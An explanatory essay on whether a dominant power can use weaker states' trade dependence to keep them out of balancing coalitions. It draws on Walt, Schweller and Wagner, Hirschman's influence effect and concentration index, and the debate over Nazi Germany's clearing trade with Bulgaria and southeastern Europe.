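# Trade dependence as a lever against balancing by weaker states

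## What is balancing, and how could trade prevent it?

In international politics, balancing means resisting a stronger or threatening power by arming or by allying with others against it. Many theorists hold that states generally do this as a power grows more dangerous, so each conquest makes the next one harder. Trade may give a dominant power a way to prevent balancing. If weaker states rely on its market and goods, their governments may conclude that joining a coalition against it would harm their countries too much. The economist Albert Hirschman set out this mechanism in 1945, using Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe as his main case. Others have since made similar arguments about Soviet trade with Finland, Russian gas, and China's restrictions on trade with countries that had displeased it.

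### The vocabulary of taking sides

The usual definitions come from the American political scientist Stephen Walt. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he defined balancing as allying with others against a threatening power, and bandwagoning as aligning with that power. He concluded that threatened states balance far more often than they bandwagon.

The political scientist Randall Schweller thought that Walt had biased his count of balancing and bandwagoning by looking only at states under threat. Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that the two behaviours have different motives. Governments balance to avoid losing what they have, and they usually bandwagon to get something they want, so a state may bandwagon even when nobody threatens it. He thought that what Walt called bandwagoning was closer to capitulation.

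The quarrel affects how a strong power can use trade. If states side with the power only out of fear, trade matters only as something the power can take away, but if they also do so for gain, the power can offer trade as well. To cover both cases, bandwagoning here means siding with the stronger or threatening power instead of resisting it, whatever the motive.

Britain balanced by armament when it built up its forces against Germany in the late 1930s, and France and Russia balanced by alliance when they joined against Germany in the 1890s. Italy bandwagoned in June 1940, when Mussolini declared war on France after Germany had nearly defeated it. Neutrality means staying out of the contest, as Austria-Hungary did in 1870, although, as Walt recounts, France had gone to war with Prussia confident of its help. Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid committing to either,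 as several Southeast Asian governments do when they trade with China and keep security ties to the United States. Alignment, the broadest term, is the side a state leans towards in security and diplomacy, with or without a formal alliance, as when Iran leaned towards the United States in the late 1940s.

A dominant power often needs only neutrality from smaller states. Schweller points out that an expanding power which is already stronger than its opponents doesn't need smaller states' active help, but wants them to stay out of the opposing coalition and will pay for that. Before he attacked the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV offered subsidies to many of the German princes and obtained a neutrality agreement from the Habsburg emperor Leopold I, who never became his ally. Trade that kept a state neutral would therefore serve the dominant power, even if the state never helped it.

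### What resistance costs a weak state

Schweller calls balancing "an extremely costly activity that most states would rather not engage in". A state that balances has to pay for weapons and soldiers, and its allies expect a say in its foreign policy. It is in the most danger after it has defied its strong neighbour and before it receives help from anyone else.

Iran went through such an interval in 1946, which Walt (1988) describes in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*. Soviet troops had left the north only that spring, and rebels friendly to Moscow still held the province of Azerbaijan. Between 13 August and 29 September, the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, and the Shah pressed the American ambassador four times to say what American help would consist of, and he answered cautiously. They removed Iran's communist party from the cabinet in October anyway. The United States did not announce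 until 28 October that it would sell Iran several million dollars' worth of military equipment. Several historians credit the ambassador's private encouragement for the Iranian decision, but Walt stresses that Qavam was already contemplating a change of course in September. On either account, Iran resisted a much stronger state without a firm promise of support, so the harm a weak state risks by balancing does not by itself determine whether it balances.

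A cut in trade adds to these costs. If the threatening power is also the country's main customer, a government that joins the opposing coalition must spend more on defence just as its exporters lose sales, its customs revenue falls, and it has less foreign currency to pay for imported weapons. If the country also buys its fuel or spare parts from that power, its existing army becomes harder to run.

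A simple inequality puts the pieces together. Let *B* be what the extra security from joining the coalition is worth to the government, *A* the cost of the arms and the alliance, *T* the loss if the dominant power stops trading, and *p* the chance that it does stop. The government gains by joining only if

*B* > *A* + *pT*.

Suppose a country has a national income of 100, arming would cost it 3 a year, and a complete halt in trade with the dominant power would cost it 5. Resistance then costs 3 if there is no prospect of a halt, an expected 5.5 if the chance is one in two, and 8 if a halt is certain. The dominant power can therefore raise the cost of resistance without using military force.

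*B* may be a weak incentive for a small state because its own contribution may hardly alter the coalition's chances. It would enjoy much of the protection whether or not it joined, but the loss of trade would fall on it alone. That loss is also immediate, while the harm from leaving a strong power unopposed may come in ten years or never. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, explains that a state may still choose to balance because allying with the dominant power means trusting it to stay benevolent, and waiting too long may leave nobody able to resist. The coalition can also reduce *T* if allies who want a dependent country on their side buy what the dominant power no longer buys.

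### The claim in four steps

The claim that trade dependence prevents balancing is a chain, and it holds only if every link does.

1. The weaker state depends on the dominant power, in the sense that an interruption of their trade would hurt it much more than it would hurt the power.
2. The power can make use of this, by threatening to stop the trade, by rewarding friendly governments with better terms, or by reshaping the interests of people inside the weaker state.
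3. The government of the weaker state changes its policy because of this.
4. The coalition against the dominant power is smaller as a result.

This lopsided, or asymmetric, dependence is not the same as a large volume of trade. A country that sends a third of its exports to one buyer can recover quickly from losing that buyer if the export is a metal that any smelter will take. But a country that sends only a tenth may be in more trouble if the export is a fruit that nobody else imports. Hirschman used the term "influence effect" for the power a state gains over partners that cannot easily do without its trade or replace it.

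Wagner (1988), in *Economic Interdependence, Bargaining Power, and Political Influence*, argued that trade dependence does not automatically produce political influence. Using bargaining theory, the formal study of how parties divide a gain between them, he argued that influence arises only where exchanging economic resources for political concessions leaves both sides better off than a bargain over the gains from trade alone. Suppose a dominant power already uses its strong position to buy a neighbour's ore at the lowest price the neighbour will accept. If it also demands that the neighbour refuse an alliance, the neighbour does better to stop selling unless the power raises the price. The power must therefore give up some of its commercial profit to get the concession, and it will do so only if it values the neighbour's neutrality more than the money. A power that expects a war may value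 neutrality that highly, so trade could still be used to prevent balancing. But dependence alone is poor evidence of influence, and one also needs evidence of what the power paid or threatened.

Reshaping interests works more slowly and requires no threat. Exporters, banks and workers whose income comes from trade with a foreign power form a domestic constituency with reason to press their government to stay on good terms with that power. Papayoanou's *Power Ties* traced this among the great powers since the late nineteenth century and found that economic ties created interests that affected how far a leader could mobilise support and resources against a threatening state. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the same pressure decides policy in small countries, which have less room to choose.

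Influence may also fail to reduce balancing. Governments concede most readily on matters they care little about, so a foreign ministry may cancel a visit or soften a speech while the defence ministry keeps buying missiles from the stronger state's rival. Such concessions show that economic pressure has some effect, but they are evidence of less balancing only if the government gives up arms or allies it would otherwise have had.

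Keeping a country out of a balancing coalition must also weaken the coalition enough to matter. By the figures Walt cites, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Allied share rose to 51.7 per cent after the United States joined, even though Russia had left. In the Second World War the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. Coalitions with margins like these can do without several small trading nations. A small country may still count for more than its output if, for example, it has oil or a railway that an army needs.

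All four links must hold, so moderate confidence in each one justifies much less confidence in the whole chain. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chain has about a 24% chance.

### Other reasons to side with the strong

Weak states side with strong ones, or fail to resist them, for reasons unrelated to trade. Three of these reasons are so common that researchers need to check for them in every case.

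Fear of invasion may also keep a weak state from balancing. Walt argues that the threat a state poses depends on its power, its nearness, its capacity for attack and how others perceive its intentions. A small neighbour of a menacing power may judge resistance hopeless, and Walt expects very weak states to bandwagon, or side with the threatening state, more than others do, especially when no ally is within reach. Dylan Motin, in a book on the neighbours of China and Russia that E-International Relations reviewed in *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, leaves trade out of his explanation of minor powers' choices. He uses just three factors: the strong state's offensive capabilities, an existing conflict with a third rival, and the support on offer from another great power. If fear is the true cause, we would expect policy to change when troops gather at the border or a protector withdraws,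 even if trade has not changed.

Schweller prefers to explain many of the best-known cases by territorial claims. Napoleon gave Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg land from the tiny German states around them, and the three joined him willingly. Hitler let Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria, among others, share in his conquests, which kept them out of a rival coalition. A government's desire to regain a lost province is strong enough to outweigh any concern for its exporters. The test is whether the government changed its alignment when someone offered it the land.

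The remaining explanation is ideology or the rulers' interest in staying in office. Mussolini admired strength and expected Germany to back his ambitions in the Mediterranean. Walt found ideology a weaker motive than the need to balance, but rulers can have narrower reasons. Steven David, whose work Schweller discusses, argued that insecure leaders in poor countries may side with a hostile foreign power because they fear their enemies at home more. Carter (2022), in *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, a statistical study of small states, likewise connects bandwagoning with internal strife. Domestic division can also produce inaction. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, used "underbalancing" for states that overlook a dangerous threat or respond feebly to it, and he expected it most where elites are divided and domestic politics constrains them. Such a state may stay out of a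 coalition for reasons unrelated to trade. If regime interest is the cause, alignment should shift when the government falls, even if trade stays much the same.

### Why trading partners that take the same side prove little

If a state trades heavily with a power and also sides with it, that alone does not show that the trade caused the alignment. Alignment may instead cause trade, since governments that already lean towards a power sign commercial treaties with it, accept its loans and lower their tariffs, while enemies embargo one another. Proximity may also cause both. Neighbours trade a great deal because transport between them is cheap, and they are easy to invade for much the same reason. A country next to a great power will often trade heavily with it and have a cautious foreign policy, but it would have been just as cautious if it had traded with other countries instead.

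Better evidence has to separate the effect of trade from the effects of other factors that accompany it. It helps if the dependence came well before the change of policy, or if two countries equally exposed to invasion but unequally dependent on trade chose different policies. Cabinet records in which ministers weigh the loss of a market are better still. They may be indispensable, because a power never has to carry out a threat that succeeds, so a researcher who counted only actual embargoes would find mostly failed threats. Dependent states that balanced anyway deserve as much attention as those that did not.

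### The expectation that trade brings peace

Earlier writers expected almost the opposite of Hirschman's mechanism. Montesquieu, in Book 20 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace, because two nations that trade become reciprocally dependent, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought that commerce was fast making war obsolete by multiplying the personal interests opposed to it. Norman Angell, an English journalist writing before 1914, argued from finance as well as trade that the economies of the great powers were by then so entangled that conquest could not be profitable. Montesquieu's argument depends on the dependence being reciprocal. If both sides would suffer equally from a break in trade, neither can use the threat of one against the other, and the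 prospect restrains them both. Hirschman's mechanism applies when one side would suffer more than the other.

Whether trade prevents war is a different question from which side a state takes. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Jack Snyder's (2015) review of a book by Dale Copeland, reports Copeland's argument that trade's effect on war depends on what states expect of future trade and on whether they think interdependence will benefit them or leave them vulnerable. This does not imply which coalitions states will join. A small state may refuse to join a coalition to protect its exports, and its refusal may keep the peace or encourage the dominant power to attack someone else. Papayoanou thinks this danger is real among great powers because a threatening state is harder to deter where commercial interests weaken the response to it, so extensive trade can make war more likely.

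## How did Hirschman explain the power that trade gives?

The German-born economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) in the United States in 1941 and 1942. He wanted to know how ordinary commerce gives one government power over another, and what trade policy a government would choose if it cared only about power. Hardly anyone noticed the book at first. The economist Barry Eichengreen recalls in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that it received one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review* and that other authors rarely if ever cited it. The University of California Press reissued it in 1980, and it is now a standard starting point for work on trade and power.

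### Two ways trade adds to power

Imports strengthen a country militarily because they let it exchange goods it could do without in a war for goods it would need. A country that sells toys and buys oil is better prepared to fight than one that makes everything for itself. Hirschman called this the supply effect. It depends on war or the threat of war, since the oil matters to other governments only because it fuels an army they have reason to fear. An enemy may cut off the imports just when the army needs them, so a government that relies on the supply effect will build up stocks in peacetime, buy from neighbours whose goods can still arrive in wartime, and try to control the sea routes.

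The influence effect works without military force. If a small country gains from trading with a large one, its government will give something up to keep the trade, perhaps a military base or its place in an alliance. The large country can ask for this because its government can stop its own traders from dealing with the small one. Hirschman regarded that power, which every sovereign state has, as the root of the influence. New Jersey's economy, for example, depends heavily on New York's. If the two were sovereign countries with the same trade, New York's government could threaten to close its market, but the US Constitution leaves commerce between the states to Congress.

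Since the influence comes from sovereignty, Hirschman did not expect freer trade to remove it. A government that leaves trade alone this year can interfere with it next year. He also did not think that a government had to plan its influence. He observed that Germany began turning towards central and southeastern Europe before Hitler took office, because Germany and the countries there were all debtors with weak currencies. The conditions that produce power, he wrote, are "not necessarily brought about by any conscious policy at all". In *Economic Interdependence, Bargaining Power, and Political Influence*, Harrison Wagner reads Hirschman's book as an argument for limiting the sovereign power of states over their own commercial policies.

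### What makes a partner afraid to lose the trade

The influence effect depends on how much losing the trade would hurt the partner and how easily the partner could replace it. Most of Hirschman's theory is about what determines these two things.

Hirschman started with a country's gain from trade, a concept he took from the English economist Alfred Marshall. The gain is the difference between what a country's imports are worth to it and what it could have made for itself with the labour and capital that went into its exports. Suppose a farming country exports wheat that took 10 units of labour and capital to grow, and receives machines that it would have needed 25 units to make at home. It gains 15, and would lose 15 if the trade stopped. Economists had always described this gain as a benefit, and Hirschman argued that it also measures the country's dependence. He drew on Marshall again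 to explain why dependence can be unequal. A rich country that stops buying from a poor one can make most of the goods itself or find tolerable substitutes, while the poor one may have no way of making the tools it used to import.

A government that wants influence over its partner should therefore want the partner to do well out of the trade, and may gain by paying it more than it has to. Suppose the large country pays 100 for a shipment of tobacco that would fetch 80 anywhere else. The sellers lose 20 a shipment if the large country stops buying. If it uses its size to force the price down to 80, it saves money, but the sellers then lose nothing when it leaves, apart from the trouble of finding a new buyer. So the aims of profit and power conflict. A large buyer can often improve its terms with a tariff, which reduces its demand and pushes down the price that foreigners receive, but the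 lower price also takes away part of what those foreigners were afraid to lose.

The large country also wants war materials from its trade, and it would get fewer of them if it offered its partner terms that were too generous. Hirschman therefore advised a power-seeking government to raise its partner's gain from trade only as far as this did not damage this supply effect.

The gain from trade measures how much poorer the partner would be once it had adjusted to doing without the trade. The loss would be greater in the first months. Tobacco land can eventually grow grain, but the drying sheds become useless, and the growers have no income while they learn a different business. Hirschman thought that this immediate loss gave the threat to stop trading much of its force. The loss is larger where people and capital cannot easily move to other work, and where farmers export a crop that their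 countrymen do not consume, because the home market cannot absorb the surplus as it could with a staple such as wheat.

The regions and industries that would lose most from an interruption of trade form a domestic constituency for good relations. A power can increase its influence by buying from people who already have political power in the other country, such as big landowners. Hirschman called such groups a "commercial fifth column", after the Spanish Civil War term for an attacking army's supporters inside the city under attack. The metaphor is harsh, since exporters who lobby for good relations are usually protecting their own incomes without any instructions from abroad. Hirschman's book asserts this mechanism more than it proves it, and evidence on whether such lobbies change policy came much later.

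### The arithmetic of Bulgaria in 1938

Even a country that gains a great deal from trade is safe if it can quickly find other customers. Hirschman used figures for Germany and Bulgaria to show how unequal two partners can be in this respect. In 1938, 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but they made up only 1.5 per cent of Germany's imports.

If Bulgaria's exports are counted as 100, Germany bought 59 and all other countries bought 41. If Germany stopped buying, Bulgaria would have to sell another 59 to customers who were taking 41, an increase of 144 per cent. If Germany's imports are also counted as 100, Germany would have to find 1.5 more from suppliers who were already sending it 98.5, an increase of about 1.5 per cent. In proportion, Bulgaria would have to expand its other trade by nearly a hundred times as much as Germany.

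If one buyer takes a fraction *s* of a country's exports, the country must raise its sales elsewhere by *s*/(1 − *s*) to replace that buyer. The required increase is 11 per cent when the share is a tenth, 33 per cent when it is a quarter, 100 per cent when it is a half and 400 per cent when it is four fifths. Because the difficulty rises much faster than the share, a power gains more from raising its share of one partner's exports from 50 to 60 per cent than from raising its share of another's from 10 to 20. It also gains more from trading with small countries than with large ones, since purchases that would be a tiny share of Britain's exports could be most of Bulgaria's.

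The 1.5 per cent figure may understate Germany's dependence on Bulgaria. Germany could easily have replaced Bulgarian goods only if it could pay for substitutes, and its weak currency made it hard to pay suppliers who wanted dollars or sterling. Once a war and a blockade began, most of the other 98.5 per cent of its imports would become harder to get too, while southeastern Europe could still deliver overland. The figures are also totals, so they don't show whether any one good was indispensable. Germany might have replaced Bulgarian tobacco with little trouble, but an ore that only one or two countries could supply would have been harder to replace, even if it made up a smaller share of the import bill.

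Still, Bulgaria could not have hurt Germany much by stopping the trade itself. Eichengreen notes that Hirschman paid little attention to retaliation, and attributes this to the imbalance of power between Germany and the countries it targeted. He contrasts those countries with China, which answered American tariffs and export controls with its own, including controls on critical minerals. He adds that a country exposed to another's influence can be expected to protect itself by stockpiling and producing more at home. Hirschman listed these policies under the supply effect, and here the weaker side would be using them.

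### A power policy in outline

Hirschman collected these arguments in a table of principles for a government that wanted as much power from its trade as possible. He deduced the principles from the theory, then compared them with what Germany had actually done. A condensed version of the table follows.

| What the government wants | How it should trade |
|---|---|
| War materials that keep arriving in wartime | Import what the armed forces need, build up stocks, trade with friendly or subject neighbours, control the sea routes |
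| Partners that gain a great deal from the trade | Sell them goods they cannot easily make, and favour poorer countries |
| Partners that would struggle to adjust if it stopped | Favour countries where labour and capital cannot easily change occupation, and encourage exports with no home market |
| Support inside the partner country | Give powerful groups there an interest in the trade |
| Partners that cannot sell elsewhere | Favour countries with little trade in total, buy goods that few others want, pay more than the world price |
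| Partners that cannot buy elsewhere | Sell specialised goods that create lasting habits of use, and balance trade country by country |

Paying above the world price raises the partner's gain from trade, but it also leads the partner's farmers to grow crops at a cost that no other buyer would cover. After a few years, the partner's exports are too expensive for anyone else, and it has to lower its costs before it can switch to other buyers. Balancing trade country by country also makes switching harder. Under clearing, where two governments settle their trade through paired accounts in their own currencies, a country that sells more than it buys can spend the surplus only with the other country.

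Small, poor, nearby farming countries fit nearly every line of the table. They can deliver in wartime, gain most from manufactured goods, have the fewest other customers, and have a total trade small enough for one buyer to dominate. A government that followed only the first line, out of fear of blockade, would also gain much of the influence. It is therefore hard to tell from trade figures alone which of the two effects a government was after.

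### An index of concentration

The second part of the book is statistical. Hirschman calculated how far the large trading nations preferred to deal with smaller ones, and how far small countries' trade depended on one or a few markets. For the latter he needed a single number for each country. He took the share of each partner in the country's exports or imports, in per cent, squared the shares, added them up and took the square root:

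*C* = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

On Hirschman's index, a country that sells all its exports to one buyer scores 100. One that sells a tenth of its exports to each of ten buyers scores √(10 × 10²), or about 32. Squaring gives large shares more weight than small ones, because having ten minor customers does not offset the dependence on a dominant one.

One buyer took 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports in 1938, so the country's export score, *C*, had to be between 59 and about 72. It would have been just above 59 if the other 41 per cent had been scattered over very many buyers, and √(59² + 41²), or about 72, if it had all gone to one second buyer.

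The index is less helpful for judging how much power one particular country has over another. Suppose one country sells a quarter of its exports to each of four buyers, and another sells 45 per cent to one neighbour and 5 per cent to each of eleven others. The first scores 50 and the second 48, so the first looks slightly more dependent, but the second is more exposed to its neighbour than the first is to any of its buyers. The index also leaves out what the goods are and what the partner would lose. Competition authorities now use the same sum without the square root, as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. For trade, economists have moved on to measures that account for how replaceable the goods are, such as the model by Ernest Liu and David Yang described in Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

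### Hirschman's own second thoughts

More than thirty years after his book appeared, Hirschman decided that it had a serious gap. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) wrote "critical notes on myself as a young man" and also criticized dependency theory, a body of work, much of it Latin American, on how unequal economic relations keep poor countries subordinate. Like him, the dependency theorists had shown how an unequal relation gives one side power but had not asked whether the inequality also sets off forces that counteract it. He now described two such forces.

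The weaker country may want to be free of domination more than the stronger one wants to dominate it, and may then accept a loss that looks unbearable on paper. Trade statistics don't measure this difference. Bulgaria's 144 per cent is an estimate of how difficult it would be to find other markets. One can perhaps guess at the economic loss from that figure, but it doesn't show how much hardship a Bulgarian government would have accepted, or for what.

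The two countries also differ in how much attention they pay to each other. A large country has relations with the whole world, and its foreign minister rarely deals with a partner that supplies 1.5 per cent of its imports. For the small country, the same relation may be the main topic of foreign policy. The small country can concentrate its best diplomats on one or two partners, and it has good reason to look for other markets while the large country is busy elsewhere. On this view, dependence should tend to decline over the years unless the stronger country works to maintain it.

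A critic might doubt that anyone could still use Hirschman's book to predict what a dependent state will do, and Hirschman himself concluded that calculations of economic power alone "are bound to be inadequate guides". But this criticism does not affect his account of how costs arise, and a partner that resists still bears them.

The attention argument fits a rich country that is at peace and has many small clients. It fits less well a power that is preparing for war and needs particular neighbours for their oil, railways or neutrality, and such a power is the most likely to face a coalition. The argument about willingness applies everywhere, but it is easy to abuse, because one can explain any outcome after the fact by saying that a dependent state cared too little if it gave way and enough if it resisted. It is useful only with evidence of resolve that is separate from the outcome, such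 as what the same government had already sacrificed for its independence.

### Does dependence produce concessions?

Wagner remarked that the reasons Hirschman gave in 1978 all lie outside the bargaining between the two countries. Wagner's own objection is that a power gets political concessions only by giving something up in return. This objection concerns the bargaining itself and would hold even if both sides were equally attentive and determined.

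An example with invented numbers shows why it doesn't matter which side depends more on the trade. Suppose trade between a power and its small partner produces a total gain of 100 a year. The partner needs the trade more, so it settles for 20 and the power takes 80. The power also wants the partner to stay out of an alliance, and staying out would cost the partner the equivalent of 10. If the partner's neutrality is worth only 6 to the power, no deal is possible, because the power would have to pay at least 10. If it is worth 30, any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both better off, and the partner stays neutral. If the dependence is reversed, so that the partner takes 80 and the power 20, the power still gains by paying for neutrality worth 30 but not for neutrality worth 6.

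The power can win a political concession by threatening to stop trading, since the partner would rather give up 10 and keep 10 than lose all 20, but only if it has not already used up that threat. A power that has pushed the commercial terms as far as its threats will take them, like the ore buyer described earlier, has no pressure left for a political demand. Wagner noted in a footnote that a large state that sets the most profitable possible tariff "will eliminate any possibility of using its trade for political influence".

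Wagner and Hirschman are closer here than they first appear. Hirschman's power-seeking government accepts less than the best commercial terms it can get, leaving its partner with a large gain so that the partner has something to lose. In Wagner's terms, the government gives up profit in exchange for influence. Some readers have defended Hirschman's book by saying that this was all he meant, and that Germany simply bought influence with high prices. Wagner rejected this defence because Hirschman had taken pains to deny that subsidies were necessary. Hirschman thought that power was potentially present in ordinary trade between big and small or rich and poor countries. And if influence were only something that governments buy from each other, it is hard to see why he would have wanted to limit their sovereignty over trade.

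The criticism applies to the claim about ordinary trade, which I think survives in a weaker form. Private firms conduct most trade at market prices, and their governments have usually not squeezed every possible gain out of their partners. A government that turns to power politics can draw on these unused gains. Eichengreen makes much the same point about the Trump administration, which used America's large market and lead in high technology for coercion, though it had not built them up for that purpose. Wagner's argument adds that a government can use each gain only once. If it takes the gain through tariffs or better prices, it can no longer use it to win a political concession.

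Wagner acknowledged that his model has limits. It has only two actors, and each knows the other's position fully. He did not think that adding actors would help Hirschman, since the limited theory available suggested that unequal dependence would matter even less when states had other possible partners. More importantly, he deliberately left out domestic politics. Governments in the model have fixed preferences, but the commercial fifth column works by changing preferences, so the bargaining objection applies least to this part of Hirschman's theory. If exporters persuade their government that an alliance against their main customer is not worth having, the government now sees neutrality as a loss of perhaps 3 rather than 10. A power that values that neutrality at only 6 would then gain by compensating the government for it. If the government sees no loss at all, the power need not offer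 anything.

A large state can also more easily afford the cost of gaining influence through trade, because a transfer that is small for it can matter a great deal to a small state. If Germany had paid a fifth more than the world price for everything it bought from Bulgaria in 1938, the premium would have been about a quarter of one per cent of Germany's import bill, but nearly a tenth of Bulgaria's export earnings.

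## Did Nazi Germany exploit its southeastern European trading partners?

Hirschman thought that a government seeking influence would pay its small partners well. Economists and historians have argued since the 1930s over whether Germany did. Some say that it took the region's tobacco, grain and oil on bad terms and left much of the bill unpaid. Others reply that it paid more than anyone else would have, at a time when few countries were buying. Both camps use much the same trade statistics, but they disagree widely because Germany paid in a currency that its partners could spend only in Germany, and the value of that currency is hard to determine.

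### From exchange control to the New Plan

In the summer of 1931 Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, was running out of foreign currency. That July the government ended the free exchange of marks and began to license imports, and firms received foreign currency according to their past imports (Accominotti, Albers and colleagues 2023, *Sovereign debt restructurings and international trade*). Bulgaria introduced its own controls in October. *Small State Autonomy in Hierarchical Regimes* (Asenova 2013), a study of Bulgaria under German and then Soviet dominance, reports that in the first seven months of 1930 the country exported more than twice the tonnage of a year earlier but earned slightly less for it.

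Clearing let two countries in this position trade without either spending foreign currency. Germany signed its first clearing agreements with eastern European countries in 1932, partly to collect old debts. In an early Bulgarian deal, the tobacco firm Reemtsma bought tobacco for 50 million leva. Three quarters of the price settled old German claims on Bulgaria, and Bulgaria had to spend the rest on German goods.

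Hjalmar Schacht, who headed both the Reichsbank and the economics ministry, announced his New Plan in September 1934. Importers now needed official permission to obtain foreign exchange for any goods. Officials could therefore choose what a firm bought and from which country, and could send orders to sellers who would accept clearing marks. A few weeks earlier, Bulgaria had agreed to exchange its entire tobacco harvest and its deteriorating old stocks for locomotives, trams and other transport equipment. Germany supplied 631 million leva's worth of the equipment out of a total of 910 million.

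### A sale of tobacco, step by step

Suppose a merchant in Sofia sells tobacco to a German cigarette firm for 100,000 marks.

1. The German firm pays 100,000 marks into an account that the Bulgarian National Bank holds at the Reichsbank in Berlin. No money leaves Germany.
2. The Reichsbank notifies the Bulgarian bank, which pays the merchant 3.25 million leva, at the fixed rate of 32.50 leva to the mark.
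3. The Bulgarian bank now owns 100,000 marks in Berlin. It cannot change them into dollars or sterling, and it can use them only for approved purchases from Germany.
4. A Bulgarian factory orders a German machine for 100,000 marks and pays the Bulgarian bank 3.25 million leva. The Reichsbank pays the German manufacturer out of the Bulgarian account, which is then empty again.

If nobody places the order in step four, Bulgaria has given up the tobacco for a claim on Germany, in effect a loan, and somebody in Bulgaria has to wait to be repaid. Neal (1979), in *The Economics and Finance of Bilateral Clearing Agreements*, thought the choice of who waited was the most important feature of the system. Romania and Yugoslavia made their exporters wait until importers had paid in enough. Bulgaria, Hungary and Greece paid exporters early with newly issued money. From February 1937 the Bulgarian bank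 bought fruit and vegetable exporters' marks in full, and the government then bought those marks from the bank, taking on the risk that the mark might fall.

The fixed exchange rate determines who gains inside Bulgaria. If the tobacco would have fetched only 2.6 million leva on the free market, the merchant gains 0.65 million by selling it to Germany for 3.25 million. But the factory also pays 3.25 million for its German machine, even if the machine is cheaper elsewhere, because it cannot get the foreign currency to buy from anyone else. Whether Bulgaria as a whole gains depends on what the machine would have cost elsewhere.

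| Price of the same machine elsewhere (million leva) | Merchant's gain | Factory's loss | Result for Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 1.25 | loses 0.6 |
| 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | breaks even |
| 3.0 | 0.65 | 0.25 | gains 0.4 |

An overvalued mark raises the leva price of both Bulgaria's exports to Germany and its imports from Germany, which moves income from Bulgarian importers to Bulgarian exporters. It doesn't prove that Germany cheated Bulgaria. Bulgaria as a whole loses if the prices of German goods rise more than the prices of its exports, or if the marks it earns remain unspent in Berlin.

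### The evidence for exploitation

Paul Einzig, a financial journalist in London, accused Germany of exploitation in *Bloodless Invasion* (1938). He thought that Germany drew weak farming countries into clearing agreements, failed to honour them, and resold the countries' produce cheaply for hard currency, which hurt their sales in other markets. In a 1958 study, the economist Frank Child argued that the agreements had significantly improved Germany's terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to its imports. He called the system "a device for monopolistic exploitation of the market".

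The best evidence that the official rates overvalued the mark comes from Yugoslavia, where exporters could sell their claims on Berlin. In the summer of 1935 they could sell at a discount of 4 per cent to the official rate of 17.6 dinars to the mark, and by November the discount was 15 per cent. Fees and the wait for payment, which earned no interest, brought the real loss to about 30 per cent. In 1936 the rate fell to between 12.83 and 14.50 dinars. Exporters bore the loss because the Yugoslav central bank didn't pay them in advance.

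Germany also ran up unpaid balances with its trading partners. Its clearing debt to Yugoslavia grew from 223 million dinars at the end of 1934 to 400 million a year later. The 400 million was worth about 23 million marks at the official rate, more than a third of what Germany bought from Yugoslavia in 1935, although the debt also included some items other than trade.

Germany also broke a promise to Bulgaria. In May 1933 the governor of the Bulgarian National Bank persuaded Berlin to pay 30 per cent of Bulgaria's export earnings into a special account, which Bulgaria could use to buy cotton, rubber, metals and other raw materials that German firms had imported. By Asenova's figures, Germany paid in 208 million of the 592 million leva it owed for 1936, and 302 million of the 985 million it owed for 1938. The Bulgarian government could not enforce the agreement.

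These debts look smaller beside Germany's total trade with the region. In 1940 the American economist Howard Ellis compiled figures for Germany's combined trade with Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia, given here in millions of marks.

| Year | Germany bought | Germany sold | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 592 | 658 | +66 |
| 1932 | 274 | 230 | −44 |
| 1934 | 316 | 222 | −94 |
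| 1935 | 413 | 320 | −93 |
| 1936 | 505 | 454 | −51 |
| 1937 | 672 | 667 | −5 |
| 1938 | 652 | 696 | +44 |

From 1934 to 1937 Germany delivered goods worth about 87 per cent of what it took from southeastern Europe. Part of the shortfall paid off old debts to German creditors, as in the Reemtsma deal. By 1938 Germany was delivering more than it received. The region thus lent Germany a good deal of money in 1934 and 1935, mostly while its farmers had few other customers, but the lending did not keep growing.

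### The evidence that Germany overpaid

Neal rejected the charge of exploitation, as did Milward (1981) in *The Reichsmark bloc and the international economy*. They argued that Germany paid above world prices and gave the region a market during the Depression. That market was very valuable to countries like Bulgaria, whose export prices had fallen by 62 per cent between 1929 and 1931 while import prices had fallen by only 28 per cent. Neither Britain nor France could buy much of the region's farm produce.

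The evidence on prices is mixed. Germany paid 7 marks more per 100 kilograms for Yugoslav lard than for American lard, although it didn't particularly need the lard. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger found that Germany paid more than world prices for Bulgarian tobacco and Romanian oil, but very little for goods that had few other buyers. A buyer seeking profit would likewise pay well only when the seller had an alternative, but the lard purchase looks more like an attempt to buy goodwill.

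Neal also used terms-of-trade estimates published in 1939, with 1929 as 100. Hungary's terms with Germany rose from 90 in 1933 to 111 in 1935, and Romania's rose from 54 in 1934 to 77 in 1937. Germany's terms with Hungary fell from 70 in 1934 to 55 in 1938, and its terms with Romania were down to 19 by 1938. These figures appear to contradict Child, since the terms improved for the small countries and worsened for Germany.

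These terms-of-trade figures are weak evidence, however. When two countries trade with each other, one country's terms should be the inverse of the other's. If Germany's terms with Romania stood at 43 in 1937, Romania's terms with Germany should have been about 233, but the table gives 77, so the two series cannot both be right. Neal himself warned that terms of trade calculated under clearing were "the product of funny money", because the payments went into blocked accounts.

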